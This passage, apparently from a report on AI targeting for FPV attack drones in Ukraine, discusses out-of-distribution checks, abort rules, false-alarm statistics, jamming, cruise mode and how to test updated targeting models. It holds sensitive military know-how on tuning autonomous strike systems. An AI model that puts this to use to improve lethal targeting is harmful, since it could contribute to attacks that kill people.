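Instead of adapting, a drone could check whether its images look unfamiliar and, if they do, hand control back to the pilot or abort. Almansour and Tonguz's tests on aerial scenes suggest that such a check would often be wrong. When set to catch 95 percent of the shifted images, the six single-image methods they tried raised false alarms on 83 to 88 percent of the familiar ones.

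If an abort rule used one image to decide each of 100 flights, 20 of them in unfamiliar conditions, the drone would abort 19 of those 20 and 66 of the 80 familiar flights, leaving 15 attacks. Many of the 19 aborts would also be unnecessary, because the networks in the study still classified most of the shifted images correctly.

The checks were fast enough, taking between 0.15 and 3.7 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics card, not counting the time to run the network itself. Tests on groups of images were better at detecting the shift. The Cramér–von Mises test detected it consistently with only 16 images for one of the networks, while a test based on the Hellinger distance rarely did so with groups that small.

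Repeated testing makes false alarms a problem again. Suppose a test has the conventional 5 percent chance of a false alarm on each group of 64 frames. A one-minute flight at 30 frames a second contains 28 such groups. If the alarms were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during the flight would be 76 percent. With a stricter threshold, the test would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real shifts.

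Handing control back to the pilot also requires a working link. Jamming often cuts the link in the last few hundred metres, where the steeper view makes unfamiliar images most likely, and a warning sent then would not reach the pilot.

Manufacturers told CSIS that VGI-9 is one of the most widely used targeting systems. It shows the pilot how badly jamming is affecting the link, and lets the pilot adjust the aim slightly after lock-on while the link holds. It also has a cruise mode that keeps height, speed and direction constant, so that the drone can cross a jammed area and the pilot can regain control on the other side.

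CSIS describes cruise mode, which the pilot has to switch on, as a way to get through jamming on the way to a target. In principle, the pilot could also use it to abort an attack after a doubtful detection, though CSIS does not describe that use. At 20 metres a second, a drone would take 30 seconds to cross the 600-metre-wide area covered by a jammer with a radius of 300 metres. The pilot could then make another attempt if the battery lasts and the drone is still within radio range.

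Without a link to the pilot, the choice between continuing and aborting has to be made in advance. If the drone cannot return, aborting saves no equipment and only prevents a hit on the wrong object. A commander attacking tanks in an empty field might reasonably turn the check off, while one attacking near a village would have reason to accept many false aborts. A warning is most useful before lock-on, when the pilot still has the video and the controls.

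### Testing an updated model before use

A new model may fix one failure and introduce another, so a team has to test it on the old conditions as well as the new ones. The Avengers' separate validation collection, which includes camouflaged and netted vehicles, can reveal forgetting if every version is tested on the same images. The collection also needs images of the latest disguises, because older images cannot show whether an update handles them.

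The test pictures should come from different days and places than the training pictures. Vilhurin and colleagues split their recordings by time and location and kept all clips from each continuous recording on the same side of the split. Otherwise, nearly identical clips could have ended up in both training and testing.

Their results also show that testing only on familiar conditions can lead a team to reject a good update. Mixing noise into the training clips lowered the score on the winter recordings from 96 to 83 percent but raised it on the spring combat recordings from 60 to 76 percent. A team with only the winter recordings would probably have dropped the change. Later improvements brought the winter score back up, so the researchers did not have to choose between the two conditions.

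Teams rarely have many test examples in the first week after conditions change. If an updated detector finds 40 of 50 vehicles under a new net, its true recall could plausibly be between 67 and 89 percent. When a team tests many versions, the best score also tends to overstate that version's true performance. If a team tested 20 detectors on 200 pictures, and each would find 80 percent of vehicles in the long run, the best would score about 85 percent by luck, assuming their errors were independent. Testing the chosen version on a second set of pictures, reserved for that purpose, would correct this.

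The team has to test the same version of the model that will fly, after compression and on the same kind of board and camera. This is difficult for a model that adapts in flight, since its weights change after the test. The team would have to test the adaptation procedure itself, on whole recorded flights in which conditions change.

Flight trials come last and use up drones. A drone that hits half the time had an even chance of passing the Ukrainian ministry's trial of guidance modules, which required two hits in three attempts. Requiring eight hits in ten attempts would lower that chance to about 5 percent, while a drone that hits 90 percent of the time would still have a 93 percent chance of passing. Ten drones per version is a small number for Ukraine, which built about 4,000 FPV drones a day in 2024. The time may be harder to spare, because each extra day of testing lowers average accuracy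 by four points in the earlier example with changes every ten days.
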